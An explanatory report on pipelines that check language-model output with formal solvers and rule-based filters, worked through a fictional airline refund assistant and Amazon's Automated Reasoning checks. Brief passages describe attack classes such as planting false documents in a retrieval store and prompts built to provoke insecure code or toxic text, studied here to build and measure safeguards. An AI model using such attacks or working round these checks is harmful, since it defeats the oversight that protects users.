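# Gray-box feedback pipelines: combining formal verification with rule-based filtering of language model outputs

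## What is a gray-box feedback pipeline?

A gray-box feedback pipeline checks a language model's output in two ways before a reader sees it. A formal check uses logical proof or exhaustive reasoning to test the text against a precise statement of what it may say. A rule-based filter blocks or edits any text that breaks one of a fixed list of written rules. If the text fails either check, the pipeline either reports the failure to the model, which writes a new version, or hands the case to a person.

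The name comes from a 2024 paper on language models in science, which describes the idea in two sentences. Engineers have since built systems that follow much the same pattern, usually under other names, including for routine jobs such as damage reports on medical devices.

### Why a language model's text needs checking

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a reply, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, write the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x as a product with one factor per token:

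L(y | x) = l(y₁ | x) · l(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · l(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

None of these factors depends on whether a sentence is true or could get a company sued, so false and legally risky sentences get their probabilities in the same way as any others. Training can lower these probabilities but rarely brings them to zero, and a busy system draws many samples. Emde and colleagues calculate that if a company's system handles ten requests a second and the company can tolerate one forbidden reply a year, the probability of such a reply must stay near one in a billion per request.

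*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that error-free training data would not be enough to prevent false output. Any model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also serve as a grader, which accepts a sentence as valid when its probability is above some threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the grader's error rate. The grader cannot do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The result has exceptions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which makes no errors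 but is useless.

### The parts

A specification states, in a formal language, what an output must or must not be. Every symbol in a formal language has one fixed meaning, as in algebra, so two careful readers will interpret the specification the same way.

The formal check tests text against the specification. It comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science that serves industries where failure is intolerable. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mentions aerospace, autonomous driving and medical devices. The usual tool is a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The paper gives the example of scheduling a meeting. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. A language model translates these facts into formulas, and the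 solver finds that Tuesday suits everyone. In the model's first attempt, however, the formulas covered only the days when each person was free. They didn't rule out that Emma and Alex were also free on Monday, so a solver could correctly return Monday. The error was in the translation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that formulas written by a language model are not guaranteed to be correct.

A rule-based filter is much cruder. It checks whether the text contains, say, a run of sixteen digits or a banned word, or lacks a required notice. Depending on the rule, it then blocks the text, redacts or rewrites part of it, adds what is missing, or refers the case to a person. It involves no proof or translation into logic. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), uses the broader word "guardrail" for any algorithm that takes in a model's input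 or output and determines whether and how to step in. Formal checks and filters are both guardrails in this sense.

Feedback is information about a failed check, sent back to a point where it can still change the output. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a formal check for language-model answers, and its *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* includes a simple code sample that uses feedback. The program collects the descriptions of the rules that an answer broke, pastes them into a new prompt, and asks the model to rewrite the answer.

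### Where the idea comes from

In the work covered here, the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box were first used to sort attacks. Dong and colleagues classified attacks by how much of a model the attacker can reach. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and can only use inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial access, typically to some of the training data, and can, for instance, plant false documents in a store from which the model retrieves information.

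In November 2024, Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center adopted the labels to sort defenses in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*. They wanted guardrails suited to research, where an invented citation or an outdated finding does real damage. In the paper's scheme, white-box methods work inside the model. They include further training and formal verification, which the paper describes as proving that the model's behavior conforms to set standards. Black-box methods, such as rule-based post-processing, leave the model unchanged and work on its output. Gray-box methods combine the two, and one entry in this class is "hybrid feedback mechanisms". The paper's example joins formal verification, which it counts as internal, with rule-based post-processing, which it counts as external,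 so that the output is "not only consistent but also ethical and legally compliant".

In descriptions of attacks, "gray-box" means that the attacker has partial access. Pantha and colleagues instead use it for a defense that combines a white-box tool with a black-box tool, which a defender can do without having partial access to anything.

The proposal itself is thin. It comes with no experiment, and the paper's conclusion leaves validation in real scientific work for later. More awkwardly, the promise about ethics and law finds no support in the paper's own summary table, which matches each strategy to twelve goals. Seven of the goals belong to trustworthiness, two to ethics and bias, two to safety and one to law. These are the entries for hybrid feedback and its two ingredients:

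| Strategy | Class | Goals credited, of 12 | Of these, under ethics, safety or law | Work cited in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | White-box | 1 (verification) | 0 | A survey of verification methods for language models |
| Rule-based post-processing | Black-box | 11 (all but uncertainty identification) | 5 | The paper on NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming such rules |
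| Hybrid feedback | Gray-box | 5 (verification, uncertainty identification, attribution, consistency, hallucination identification) | 0 | A paper on red-teaming |

In the table, a filter alone serves eleven goals, but a filter plus a proof serves only five. The combination should serve at least the same eleven unless the two methods interfere with each other. One of the five is uncertainty identification, which neither method serves alone. Pantha and colleagues do not explain these differences. They cite *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues in which one model writes questions meant to draw harmful replies out of another, with no formal proof involved. Most likely, nobody worked the row out in detail. Pantha and colleagues name a design and give a plausible reason to try it, but the evidence has to come from systems that other people built.

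### What "internal" can mean

The word "internal" is ambiguous, and its meaning matters a great deal in practice. It can refer to the model's weights, in which case a proof would show that the model never produces a certain kind of text for any prompt in some large class. This reading best fits the paper's description of formal verification, which mentions the model's behavior. Such proofs are very hard to get for text because, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains, sentences lack the smooth ranges of small variations that let a prover reason about images.

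"Internal" can also refer to the pipeline. The model writes a draft, meaning the text before any check has passed or changed it, and the formal check proves a property of that draft before it leaves the system. Each proof covers only one reply, so the pipeline has to run the check on every reply. But the check places no requirements on the model, which may run on another company's servers.

Working systems tend to check the draft or the conversation around it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) judges candidate responses to prepare training data. A language model records attributes of the prompt and of each response, such as whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules, which a solver has checked for conflicts, then turn those attributes into a verdict. AWS's product is another example, as is HAIMEDA, a system for writing damage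 reports on medical devices. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, which is built around an unmodified model and applies logic before the model writes anything. One of its rules holds back the request until the form contains either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party concerned. After the model writes a draft, the system checks that dates and identifiers match the source exactly, scores free text by how close its meaning is to the source, and sends unresolved cases to the person writing the report. In the evaluation, it caught over 83% of invented details such as dates and numbers, and 72% of invented claims in free text.

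*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) outlines a stricter pipeline for working on the data behind the European Train Control System, a railway signaling standard. An engineer describes a change in plain language, the model proposes an edit to the database, a solver checks the edit against every rule that applies to it, and the engineer confirms it.

If the formal check examines only the draft, the whole pipeline is black-box in Dong and colleagues' sense, because neither check inspects the model's internals. From here on, this report still uses "gray-box" to mean the pairing of proof with fixed rules. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) uses the term differently, defining a grey-box evaluation as an audit of a whole application, including its users and house rules, without access to the model's internals.

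### The steps

With the draft as the thing under test, the pipeline runs as follows.

1. **Draft.** The model writes a reply to the user's request.
2. **Translation.** A program, usually a second language model or another call to the same one, turns the claims in the draft and the relevant facts from the conversation into logical formulas. The technical word for this is autoformalization.
3. **Formal check.** A solver compares the formulas with the specification. It may find that the draft follows from the rules, that it contradicts them, or that the formulas leave the matter open.
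4. **Filter.** The rule-based filter goes through its list and blocks, redacts, rewrites or completes the text, or marks it for a person.
5. **Release.** A draft that has come through both checks goes to the user.
6. **Repair or escalation.** After a failure, the pipeline sends the model a description of what went wrong, and the new draft starts again at the translation step. This cycle is the repair loop. When a set number of attempts has failed, or when the translation is too ambiguous to test, the case goes to a person.

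Real systems depart from this plan. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS's formal check returns findings but never blocks anything. The customer's own software determines whether to serve the answer, rewrite it or ask the user to clarify. Word filters and personal-data redaction are separate components of the same product.

A pipeline can pass a draft that breaks a rule (a false acceptance) or stop a draft that breaks none (a false rejection). Some false acceptances happen without any malfunction. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the specification has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find this sentence valid even though its logic is correct.

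### An example: the airline assistant

AWS introduced its product with a demonstration about a fictional company, Unicorn Airlines. A passenger at the airport asks whether they can correct a misspelled name in person. The sample answer is yes, but the check flags it as invalid because the policy accepts such corrections only by email.

The example for the rest of this account is a different airline, also fictional, whose assistant answers questions about refunds. Its policy says that a refund is due exactly when three conditions hold together: the airline cancelled the flight or delayed it by more than 3 hours, the passenger did not travel, and the request came within 90 days. As a specification:

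refund due ⇔ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬travelled ∧ days ≤ 90

Here ⇔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The variable "delay" is in hours, and "days" is the number of days until the request. The brackets show that the "or" joins only the cancellation and the delay, which readers of the English version have to infer from common sense.

The filter has two rules of its own. No message may contain a full card number. Every message about a refund must end with the sentence "Refund requests close after 60 days." That sentence is out of date, but the rule is still in the filter.

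A passenger writes in, and the model drafts this reply: "Your flight had a delay of 4 hours. You did not travel, and your request reached us after 30 days. No refund is due to your card", followed by all sixteen digits of the card number.

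## Can the model itself be verified?

Pantha and colleagues label formal verification "white-box," which, taken literally, means proving something about the model's weights. Researchers produce such proofs, but mostly for small neural networks that classify images or control machines.

### What a proof about a network covers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A test checks a single input. Verification, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) define it in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, means deciding whether every input in a stated set gives an output with a stated property:

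for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property. X might contain a photograph and every image that differs from it by at most one brightness step per pixel, and ψ might be that the output label is "cat". In practice a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property, and showing that none exists proves that the property holds for every input in X.

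Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a network with a single neuron might compute ReLU(2x + 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. If x is between −1 and 1, then 2x is between −2 and 2, and 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the output is between 0 and 3. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs and proves, for instance, that the output never exceeds 3.5 for any x in that range.

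The intervals become too wide with more neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so each result lies in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds the two results, x₂ cancels out and the true answer is 2x₁, which also lies in [−2, 2]. Interval propagation gives [−4, 4], because it treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to reach 2 at once. A verifier checking whether the sum stays below 3 would return "unknown", although the property is true.

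Each later layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with plain intervals in parts of several networks, the final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. Such bounds are still valid because they contain every possible output, but they are too wide to confirm much.

Better tools track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being negative or positive, and bound each case separately. The number of cases can double with every split. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

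### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's yearly competition, which thirteen tools entered. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. Verifiers have bugs too. The fourth-placed tool returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

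The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (essentially its weights). It accounted for only 18 problems, some of which let a single pixel vary. Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound. The benchmark devoted to transformers uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and its makers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable language model, has 70 billion parameters, roughly a million times as many as either classifier. Another benchmark includes image generators much larger than these two classifiers, some of them partly transformers, but only five numbers vary in their input.

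The competition's only language benchmark, safeNLP, uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One of them identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that processes those numbers. The benchmark's makers suggest using such verified classifiers to screen inputs to larger systems, which is a more modest goal than verifying those systems.

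Outside the competition, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million parameters. They took 50 inputs, let the numbers that represent each token vary slightly, and checked whether the model's first choice for the next token could change. In 45 cases the first choice provably stayed ahead of the 19 runners-up, and in 20 it stayed ahead of the whole vocabulary. But the variations covered only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the tested region contains no other sentence. The method also relies on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and doubled for safety, so it falls a little short of a full proof.

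*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check explanations of what parts of a transformer do. At GPT-2's scale, it verifies one skill, closing a quotation mark, and does so on a component built to stand in for the model's own mechanism.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try all of them before it can confirm that the model behaves correctly on every one.

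### "Harmful" is not a formal property

Faster tools would help with size, but a verifier would still need a predicate, which is a test with a definite yes or no for every possible output. "Contains sixteen digits in a row" is a predicate over strings of tokens, but "misleading" is not. The airline assistant's sentence "No refund is due" is wrong for the passenger in the example, whose flight was 4 hours late, and right for someone whose flight was 2 hours late. No test of the words alone can separate the two cases, but the airline can solve this by putting its policy and the passenger's details into the specification. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions for "harmful".

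*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues more generally that formal methods need a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we had one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This is slightly overstated, since a network that warns aircraft of collisions can have exact safety limits and still be useful. But the argument applies reasonably well to terms like "harmful", which are hard to define precisely.

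One way around the problem is to define harm by example. *Beyond Red-Teaming* tried this on three classifiers that flag toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded the numbers that reached its last layer, and drew boxes around those points. The last layer is simple enough to check exactly. The check finds the point in each box with the lowest toxicity score by taking, for each number, the end of its range that lowers the score most. If that point still scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

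Every arrangement of boxes failed the check on all three classifiers. It is hard to know how much this matters, because nobody can turn a point in the box back into text, and the gap may not correspond to anything a person could write. The proof is exact for the boxes, but the boxes only roughly represent harm. A single box around the Llama classifier's points caught only 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

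### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

Other methods get by with partial access, namely the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use them to ask how likely a model is to break a rule, given one fixed prompt. The rule can be any program that returns a definite pass or fail for a finished reply. Their verifier computes two guaranteed bounds on the probability that the reply passes:

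- lower bound = total probability of the finished replies that passed
- upper bound = 1 − total probability of the finished replies that failed

The verifier builds a tree of partial replies and always processes the most probable one it has not yet resolved. If that reply is finished, the verifier applies the test. If not, it runs the model once and adds every possible next token to the tree. The bounds are valid whenever the process stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of processing the replies reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

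Suppose the airline's passenger asks whether a refund is due, and a reply passes if it contains the word "Yes". The bounds start at 0 and 1. The first run of the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.4 and everything else 0.1. The second run shows that the reply ends right after "Yes" with probability 0.6, so the complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The third run shows that the reply ends right after "No" with probability 0.9, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The bounds are now 0.30 and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The gap of 0.34 is the total probability of the replies that the verifier has not finished exploring.

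Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt included instructions designed to provoke bad behavior. One test looked for real email addresses from the Enron archive, another for insecure computer code, and a third for toxic text, as scored by a classifier called Detoxify. They called a prompt risky if its probability of passing was provably below 0.9, and safe if it was provably 0.9 or more. These are the counts for code and toxicity:

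| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The method took about two minutes per prompt. On toxicity, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that sampled replies at random, and it needed fewer runs of the model.

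This is real progress, since the guarantees hold for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the guarantees are weak. A "safe" prompt may still produce a bad reply one time in ten, whereas Emde and colleagues calculated that a busy service needs odds nearer one in a billion. The verifier cannot establish odds close to that because it does not explore partial replies with a probability below 0.001 on these two tasks. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, which is too short for the airline assistant's draft, and longer replies take more computation to verify. The toxicity figures are about Detoxify's scores, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen test.

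They also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, the answer that followed was provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. Checking only the reasoning would therefore miss these risky answers.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but use patterns in the model's internal activity to steer toward harmful replies. Each harmful reply they find raises a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it can't prove that a prompt is safe because it doesn't provide an equally firm upper bound.

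### Constrained decoding

Software with access to the next-token probabilities can also prevent the model from breaking certain rules. In constrained decoding, a grammar defines which outputs are well formed. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the grammar and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 (*Constrained Decoding*, 2026).

Suppose the airline wants its assistant to fill in a form with the field "refund due", which must be "true" or "false". The model's next-token probabilities are in the second column:

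| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | 0 |
| false | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| true | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0 |

The form will now always contain a permitted value, but the passenger is owed a refund, so that value will be wrong three times out of four. The method guarantees the format of a finished output but has no bearing on whether it is true. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of error "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema is a description of the required format.

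Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse. In *The Format Tax* (2026), models answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format. Adding masking lowered accuracy to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Masking also raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by at most 5.7 points in either direction, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Constrained Decoding* argues that masking generally improves the final answer when the prompt, the format and the preceding reasoning stay the same.

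Part of the disagreement probably comes from where the mask applies. A small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format leaves little room for them. The argument in *Constrained Decoding* concerns a mask on the answer alone, after the model has reasoned freely. That seems the better design, but a 25-point loss on one model is reason enough to test any model before enforcing a format on it. The constraint can also slow models down. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school math problems with the constraint.

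### What is provable today

As of late 2026, engineers can prove that a small network behaves as specified across a defined region of inputs. For a full-size language model, they can bound the probability that short replies to one prompt pass a mechanical test, and they can force its output to follow a grammar. They can also prove cryptographically that an output came from particular weights, as *Sable* (2026) describes. Earlier systems did this for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per run. Such a proof would help an airline that rents its model from another company, but it wouldn't show that the model's refund advice is correct.

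Nobody can prove that a full-size language model will never write something false or harmful, whatever the prompt. To prove anything about the content of a reply, a pipeline has to work on the draft.

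## How can a formal check be run on text?

A formal check requires translating both the policy and the draft into formulas. The operator translates the policy once, in advance, and a program translates each new draft using the same variables. A solver then checks the draft's formulas against the policy's. The solver's step is exact, so a wrong result usually comes from an error in one of the translations.

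### The airline draft, step by step

The airline's policy is already a formula:

refund due ⇔ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬travelled ∧ days ≤ 90

The sign ⇔ packs several rules into one line. Written separately, with ⇒ for "if … then", they are:

- Rule 1: refund due ⇒ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3)
- Rule 2: refund due ⇒ ¬travelled
- Rule 3: refund due ⇒ days ≤ 90
- Rule 4: ((cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬travelled ∧ days ≤ 90) ⇒ refund due

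Each of the first three rules gives a condition that every refund must meet. Rule 4 grants the refund when all the conditions hold.

The translator splits the draft into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a claim, which is what the draft concludes from them:

- Premises: delay = 4, ¬travelled, days = 30
- Claim: ¬refund due

The draft doesn't mention a cancellation, so the translation leaves "cancelled" open. The solver now looks for values of the variables that make the rules, the premises and the claim all true:

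1. The delay is 4, so "delay > 3" is true.
2. An "or" is true when either side is true, so "cancelled ∨ delay > 3" is true whether or not the airline cancelled the flight.
3. "¬travelled" is one of the premises.
4. The number of days is 30, so "days ≤ 90" is true.
5. Every condition in rule 4 holds, so "refund due" must be true.
6. The claim requires "refund due" to be false. It can't be both, so no values work.

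If the rules and the premises are right, the claim must be wrong. The argument used only rule 4, the premises and the claim. Solvers can report which formulas conflict, so a check can identify the rule that a draft breaks, which here is rule 4.

The usual tool for a formal check is an SMT solver. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) describes such a solver as typically having two main parts. One handles "and", "or" and "not", and the other handles a particular subject such as arithmetic, where it might check whether "delay = 4" agrees with "delay > 3".

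The check does not detect the sixteen-digit card number at the end of the draft, because no formula mentions card numbers. It also does not test whether the premises are true. If the flight was really 2 hours late, the passenger is owed nothing, but the check would still reject "no refund is due" because it uses the 4-hour delay stated in the draft. The airline has to compare the delay with its flight records separately.

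### The possible verdicts

With different drafts, the same rules lead to four different verdicts. The names in the table are those of Amazon's product.

| Verdict | What the solver finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The rules and the premises cannot all be true | "You took the flight and a refund is due to you, so your request was on time." |
| Invalid | The rules, the premises and the claim cannot all be true | The draft above |
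| Valid | The rules, the premises and the opposite of the claim cannot all be true | The same facts, followed by "A refund is due." |
| Satisfiable | Both the claim and its opposite fit the rules and premises | "Your flight was 4 hours late and you did not travel. A refund is due." |

The solver has to test for "impossible" first. In that row, the premises are "travelled" and "refund due", which contradict rule 2. No values make the rules and premises true together, with or without the opposite of the claim, so the draft would pass the test for "valid". Any other claim based on those premises would pass too, because every claim follows logically from a contradiction.

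"Satisfiable" means that the formulas don't settle the question. The draft in the last row omits the date of the request. The refund is due if the request was made after 30 days, but not if it was made after 100. A solver can return both cases, which shows the operator what is missing. Many human readers would accept this draft as roughly right, but it does not pass the check, and this strictness has a drawback in practice.

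### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an AWS product publicly available as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, applies this method to real policy documents. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how ARc works and how well it performs, and list adopters in education, finance and logistics.

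ARc first turns the policy document into a policy model, a list of variables and rules. It splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out statements with a clear logical meaning and writes them as formulas. If a formula is malformed, the language model gets the error message and tries again. Different passages may use different names for the same thing, such as "hours late" and "length of delay", so ARc merges variables with similar meanings. It also renames variables that share a name but mean different things. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

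People can then vet the policy model. Software flags unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Reviewers can read each rule in stilted but exact English, generated from fixed templates so that no language model can add mistakes. They can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or have the solver generate test cases. The solver's verdict on a case it generated provably follows from the rules, so a reviewer who disagrees with it has found a mistake in the policy model.

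An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the document states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later, it lists exceptions. They gave ARc the case of a passenger who was denied boarding, with the answer that a refund is due. ARc returned "impossible" and named two rules:

- (flight operated ∧ ¬travelled) ⇒ ¬refund
- denied boarding ⇒ refund

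A person reads the later rule as an exception to the earlier one. Formulas have no such convention, so someone has to write the exception into the first rule. Other problems were in the document itself. A passenger may get a refund after a delay of 5 hours, but the document doesn't make clear whether this applies to someone who took the delayed flight, and only the airline can settle that.

To check an answer, ARc has three language models translate it separately. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so "delay > 3" and "3 < delay" count as the same. By default, all three must agree before ARc gives a verdict on the claim. If they don't, ARc reports the translation as ambiguous and shows two readings and a case in which they differ. ARc has two other outcomes, one for text that the variables cannot express, such as a remark about the weather, and one for text that is too long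 to process.

One example in the paper shows what a solver can catch. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at $0.60 each, in lots of five, and each credit pays for $1 of admission, up to half the price. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

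- **Without credits:** 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = 32.50, which comes to $35.75 with tax. The visitor is 35 cents short.
- **With 15 credits:** 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125. The credits pay for $15 of this and cost $9, so the visitor spends 23.125 + 9 = 32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. That is just enough.

Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer correct. Both reasoned that credits reduce the discount and so would only make things worse. ARc returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. Newer models may well get this right, but the solver found the loophole without relying on a guess that credits might matter.

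### How often ARc is right

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often depend on conditions. They started from 391 questions and answers and made wrong versions by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging answers that contradict each other. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not pass. They ran every example three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. Nobody vetted the policy models for this test.

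They define soundness as a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers passed as valid ÷ all decisions)

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker passes. The last column of this table follows from their counts:

| Checker | Soundness | Recall | Wrong answers passed, of 558 | Share of passed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 5.6% |
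| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 | 1.3% |

The headline figure of 99.4% is the share of all answers that the checker did not wrongly approve. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher by withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because their customers want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. A passenger who reads an approved answer wants to know whether that answer is right, and about one in eighteen approved answers on this test was wrong.

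The main drawback of ARc's caution is low recall. It passed only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, and the rest would go back to the model for rewriting or on to a person. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a chat. An and colleagues argue that a false acceptance does far more harm than a false rejection in regulated industries. That is reasonable for refunds or loans, but an airline may get little use from a chatbot that sends most of its correct answers to staff.

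On 62 test items about Ryanair's policy, several hours of human vetting raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of wrong approvals from two to zero. But the test included only 18 wrong answers, and a checker that passed 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of the 18 about one time in twenty. The reviewers had also used some of the tests during vetting, and only about a third were new.

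It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from logic. With a single translation, ARc does about as well as three language-model judges that read the document and vote. In a separate comparison, judges that read ARc's rules instead of the document reached 98.9% soundness with 24.7% recall. The judges don't provide a list of the rules behind a verdict that a separate theorem prover can confirm. For a company that has to explain its decisions to a regulator, such a list may matter more than a percentage point of soundness.

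### Measured soundness and logical soundness

Logicians use "soundness" in a stricter sense. A solver is logically sound if everything it proves follows from its formulas, so this kind of soundness has no error rate, apart from software bugs. ARc's 99.4% is measured soundness, a rate that An and colleagues found by testing the whole system on one set of questions. It could differ for another company's policy.

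Both can be true of the same product. When ARc passed a wrong answer, the solver had presumably proved something true about formulas that didn't match the policy or the answer. (Some of the test's labels may also have been wrong.) Using three models to translate reduces such mismatches, but it can't make the result as certain as the proof.

### Why translation is the weak step

A machine can check that a formula is well formed. It has no complete way to check that the formula means what the sentence means. Suppose the translator puts the brackets in the airline's policy in the wrong place:

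refund due ⇔ cancelled ∨ (delay > 3 ∧ ¬travelled ∧ days ≤ 90)

The solver finds no contradiction in this formula, and the verdict on the example draft stays the same. But under the formula, a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled and who asks for a refund after 200 days is owed one, although the real policy denies it. The error stays hidden until someone tests a case like that. Comparing several translations of the sentence won't reveal the error if they all contain it.

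Brunello and colleagues surveyed research on autoformalization into first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to the signs used here. They point out that a formula doesn't contain the meaning of its symbols. A translator might write "A is a cube" as Cube(A), but a solver would process P(A) the same way. A translation is faithful only relative to a vocabulary, which lists the symbols with a plain-language definition of each and sometimes includes background rules.

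Often more than one vocabulary is reasonable. In their example, "Every student passed some exam", one translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. A cruder one gives each student a single property, "passed some exam", and so can't record which exam it was. A finer one adds grades. All three are correct, but they support different conclusions. The airline's variable "travelled" is similarly crude. It has no good value for a passenger who flew out but whose return flight the airline cancelled. The translator has to choose true or false, and the proof will be valid either way.

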